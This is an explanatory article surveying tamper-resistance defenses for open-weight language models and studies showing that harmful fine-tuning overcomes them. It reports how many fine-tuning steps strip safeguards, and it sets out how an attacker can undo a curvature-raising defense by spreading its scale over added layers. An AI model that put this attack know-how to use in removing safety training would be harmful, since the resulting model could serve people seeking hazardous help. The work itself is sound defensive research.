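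### Four ways to prepare for an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues looked for a common weakness in fifteen defenses. Most of the fifteen try to stop a model from learning harmful answers, which they call anchoring. The others use self-destruction, which lets the model learn the answers but tries to make its general ability collapse. The training objectives follow four templates. Here A is the ordinary alignment loss, which covers both refusals and usefulness, C is the loss on general tasks, and h is the harmful loss:

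| Template | Objective | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stable region | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}A(w+\delta)+\lambda C(w)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | $A(w)-\beta h(w)+\alpha P(w)$ | RepNoise |
| Simulated attack | $A(w)+\lambda R(w')$ | Booster, TAR, Antibody, CTRAP |
| Coupling | $A(w)+K(w)$ | SDD, SEAM |

Δ is the set of weight or internal-vector perturbations that the defender may train against. P penalizes useful structure in the internal vectors for harmful text. R penalizes the model at w′, the weights after a simulated attack. K links progress on harmful answers to damage elsewhere.

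CTRAP simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation. SEAM trains the model so that gradient steps reducing the harmful loss tend to increase the loss on useful tasks. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that an attacker who reverses this will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

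The templates overlap. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under "stable region" in their table but discuss it as a simulated attack in the text. The weakness they identify is that nothing enforces these protections after release, and it doesn't depend on the exact grouping. Δ has a limited size, a simulated attack has a limited length, and the other two templates shape vectors or gradients that later training can change.

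This argument doesn't prove that protection stops at the limit used in training. PATCHER, for example, gave some protection against attacks much longer than the ones it simulated. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular defense generalizes beyond its training.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β). They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps), using LoRA at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also fine-tuned the four undefended models in the same way, which added 12 runs.

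They measured every model at 21 points during training. Harmfulness was the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 unseen prompts, and capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total.

In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. An increase in every run is only limited evidence of failure, because a model that starts close to zero can hardly become less harmful, and an increase of 0.022 would not count as a failed defense by most standards. A comparison with the undefended models is more informative.

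### Telling delay from prevention

Longer fine-tuning can show whether a defense prevents harm or only delays it, because if it only delays harm, the defended model eventually catches up with the undefended one. After three epochs on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses had prevented almost no harm. The six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

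Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning, but their results suggest that the delay was often short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same part of training as in the undefended model.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured the delay in steps. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology until the models answered more than 60% of the test questions correctly. These are average step counts over three runs, at the lowest learning rate tested and at rates 10 and 30 times higher:

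| Model | Lowest rate | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | Not reached in 510 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 66 | 66 |

The model with no defense also needed some training because it started at 48%. At the lowest rate, the defenses protected substantially, and TAR's accuracy was still only 31% after 510 steps. At 10 times that rate, TAR more than tripled the length of the attack, but only to 66 steps. Adding SAM to NPO delayed the attack by three steps, which is within the variation between runs. Domenic Rosati, the lead author, also led the development of RepNoise, so he had no obvious interest in showing that it failed.

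VAA on Zephyr was the main exception in the 72-run study. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate, which looks like prevention within the length of the test. But the defended model was much weaker at release, with a capability of 42.5% compared with 66.4% for undefended Zephyr, and it ended at 37.8% after fine-tuning at the highest rate.

In other runs, capability fell as harmful answers returned. VAA on Qwen3 reached a harmfulness of 0.363 at the highest rate and ended at 0.241, while capability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would score on four-option questions, which left the attacked model of little use. CTRAP on Zephyr was less successful, since harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell by only 7 points. With Vaccine on Llama-2, however, capability increased from 45.1% to 53.7% as harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

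Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting, with one harmful dataset. They also had to adapt SAM-unlearning, a method built to remove biology knowledge, to refusing harmful requests. The study's two simulated-attack defenses, Booster and CTRAP, simulate only a single step, so the results provide little evidence about methods that train against long attacks.

PATCHER, one of those methods, came out in June 2026, and nobody outside its team seems to have published a test of it yet. Each of the 72 runs used 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, about 17 times as many as the attack in the PATCHER team's main test. An outside test of that length, with a search over learning rates, would be much harder than the team's own.

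The PATCHER team's tests of Booster agree with the TamperBench results. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, Booster was not clearly better than SFT after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets, though the earlier doubts about the team's baselines apply here too.

### Why local protection can run out

A short calculation shows how a defense can work near the released weights and fail further away. Let g be the length of the harmful gradient at release. Suppose the harmful loss is M-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. Moving the weights by a distance r can then lower the harmful loss by at most

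$$gr+\frac{M r^2}{2}$$

With g = 0.1 and M = 10, the limits are:

| Distance r | Gradient term | Curvature term | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |

Increasing the distance r tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, raises the limit 85-fold. Booster mainly reduces g, but even with g = 0 the limit at r = 1 would be 5. By the earlier estimate, one LoRA step at a learning rate of 0.00001 is up to about 0.04 long, so as few as 25 steps in a constant direction could cover a distance of 1.

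The bound permits such a fall but does not predict it, because the loss might also stay level or rise along the attacker's path. The loss also can't fall below zero. Distance from the original weights isn't the whole explanation, since in the earlier experiment by Lu and colleagues the harmful score rose steeply while that distance barely changed.

Lower curvature lets the attacker take longer steps, so Rosati and colleagues doubt that simply flattening the harmful loss will work, even though the formula seems to favor a small M. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1/M is guaranteed to lower an M-smooth loss by at least g²/(2M). With g = 0.1, that is 0.0005 for M = 10 and 0.05 for M = 0.1. The attacker's guaranteed progress per step is a hundred times as large on the flatter loss because each step is a hundred times as long. Flatness therefore helps the defender most when something else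 limits how far the attacker can move.

### Making training unstable on purpose

Rosati and colleagues did the opposite and increased the curvature. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. If a loss has curvature 20 along one weight and 1 along another, the limit is 0.1. Raising the larger curvature to 20,000 lowers the limit to 0.0001, so progress along the other weight takes about 1,000 times as many steps.

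Their method, SpecDef, does this by multiplying the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the effect on the output. It uses as a defense the same kind of rescaling that Dinh and colleagues raised as an objection to sharpness. With a multiplier of 10,000, attacks on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B diverged at all five learning rates. Even larger multipliers hardly changed the model's ordinary test scores.

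But Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. The attacker can enlarge the model to spread the extra scale over more layers. Replacing each original layer with k layers reduces a multiplier to its k-th root, so 1,000,000 becomes 1,000 with two layers and 100 with three. The attacker's work therefore grows only slowly as the defender increases the multiplier.

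The test used a model with 360 million parameters. Undoing multipliers of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million required models about 4, 6 and 10 times as large. In the slowest case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That might deter a casual attacker, but not one with a large budget.

Rosati and colleagues apply this limit to any defense that works by slowing convergence, but their proof covers only changes that raise curvature while keeping the model's outputs the same. Vaccine, Booster and TAR also change the outputs, so the theorem doesn't directly show that this attack would defeat them, though experiments have shown that simpler attacks often defeat them.

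### What a guarantee would require

None of these defenses guarantees that an attack will need some minimum number of updates. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, call such a guarantee a certificate and define it as a lower bound on the number of updates that holds for every attack in a stated family.

In the distance calculation, for example, if g = 0.1 and M = 10, lowering the harmful loss by 2 requires moving the weights by at least 0.62. If no update could move them by more than 0.04, every attack would need at least 16 updates. This would be a certificate only if M held along the attacker's whole path and the size of each update were limited. A provider can set such a limit, but nobody can impose one on a person who has the weights.

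Removing information doesn't provide a certificate either. Suppose a model outputs ax, where the input x is 1 or −1 and the correct output is x. If the developer releases it with a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the correct answer. But the loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a gradient of −1 at a = 0, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives a = 1 and makes the output correct for both inputs.

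Rosati and colleagues then compared two 6.9-billion-parameter models, one of which had hazardous biology filtered out of its training data. They trained both on biology questions for 293 steps of plain gradient descent. The filtered model then scored 58.5% on those same questions, and the unfiltered one scored 68.9%. Rescaling some of the filtered model's weights before this training, without changing its outputs, raised its final score to 69.3%. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

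The paper goes a little too far in describing the filtered model's apparent resistance as an artifact of how its weights are scaled. On questions outside the attack data, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so some benefit from filtering may remain, although the difference is uncertain with three runs. Optimizers such as Adam may also respond differently to rescaling. Still, comparisons of attack times, like comparisons of sharpness, can mislead because both depend on a weight scale that doesn't affect the model's answers.

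### When delay is worth having

Tamirisa and colleagues consider progress on tamper resistance tractable. Qi and colleagues accept that a defense against limited attacks can be useful if its designers state the limits. They compare such a defense to a safe with a TL-15 rating, which means the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

The comparison also shows why delay is less useful for open weights. Fifteen minutes can be enough for a guard to arrive, but nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model. The attacker can try again after every failure and needs to succeed only once to have a harmful model that others can copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. TAR's increase from 20 steps to 66 therefore adds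 almost nothing to the attacker's time or expense.

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can stop it before the delay runs out. TamperBench approximated this by limiting the attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. It tuned the defenses against this weaker attack, then searched for new attack settings against the tuned models. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base Llama-3-8B. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, the same tuned models all reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

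A provider can also exert control by capping the learning rate. At the lowest rate in the biology experiments, the undefended model recovered in 93 steps, while none of the defended models in the table recovered within 510. However, a cap might make the service less useful to customers whose own tasks need more training.

Delaying the loss of safeguards can also help people who remove them by accident. Rosati and colleagues call this a safety problem, and call stopping a determined attacker a security problem. In the TamperBench tests, fine-tuning on harmless data raised average harmfulness to 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to 0.26 with CRL, a defense that trains the model to keep its internal vectors for harmful and harmless text apart. Under malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.
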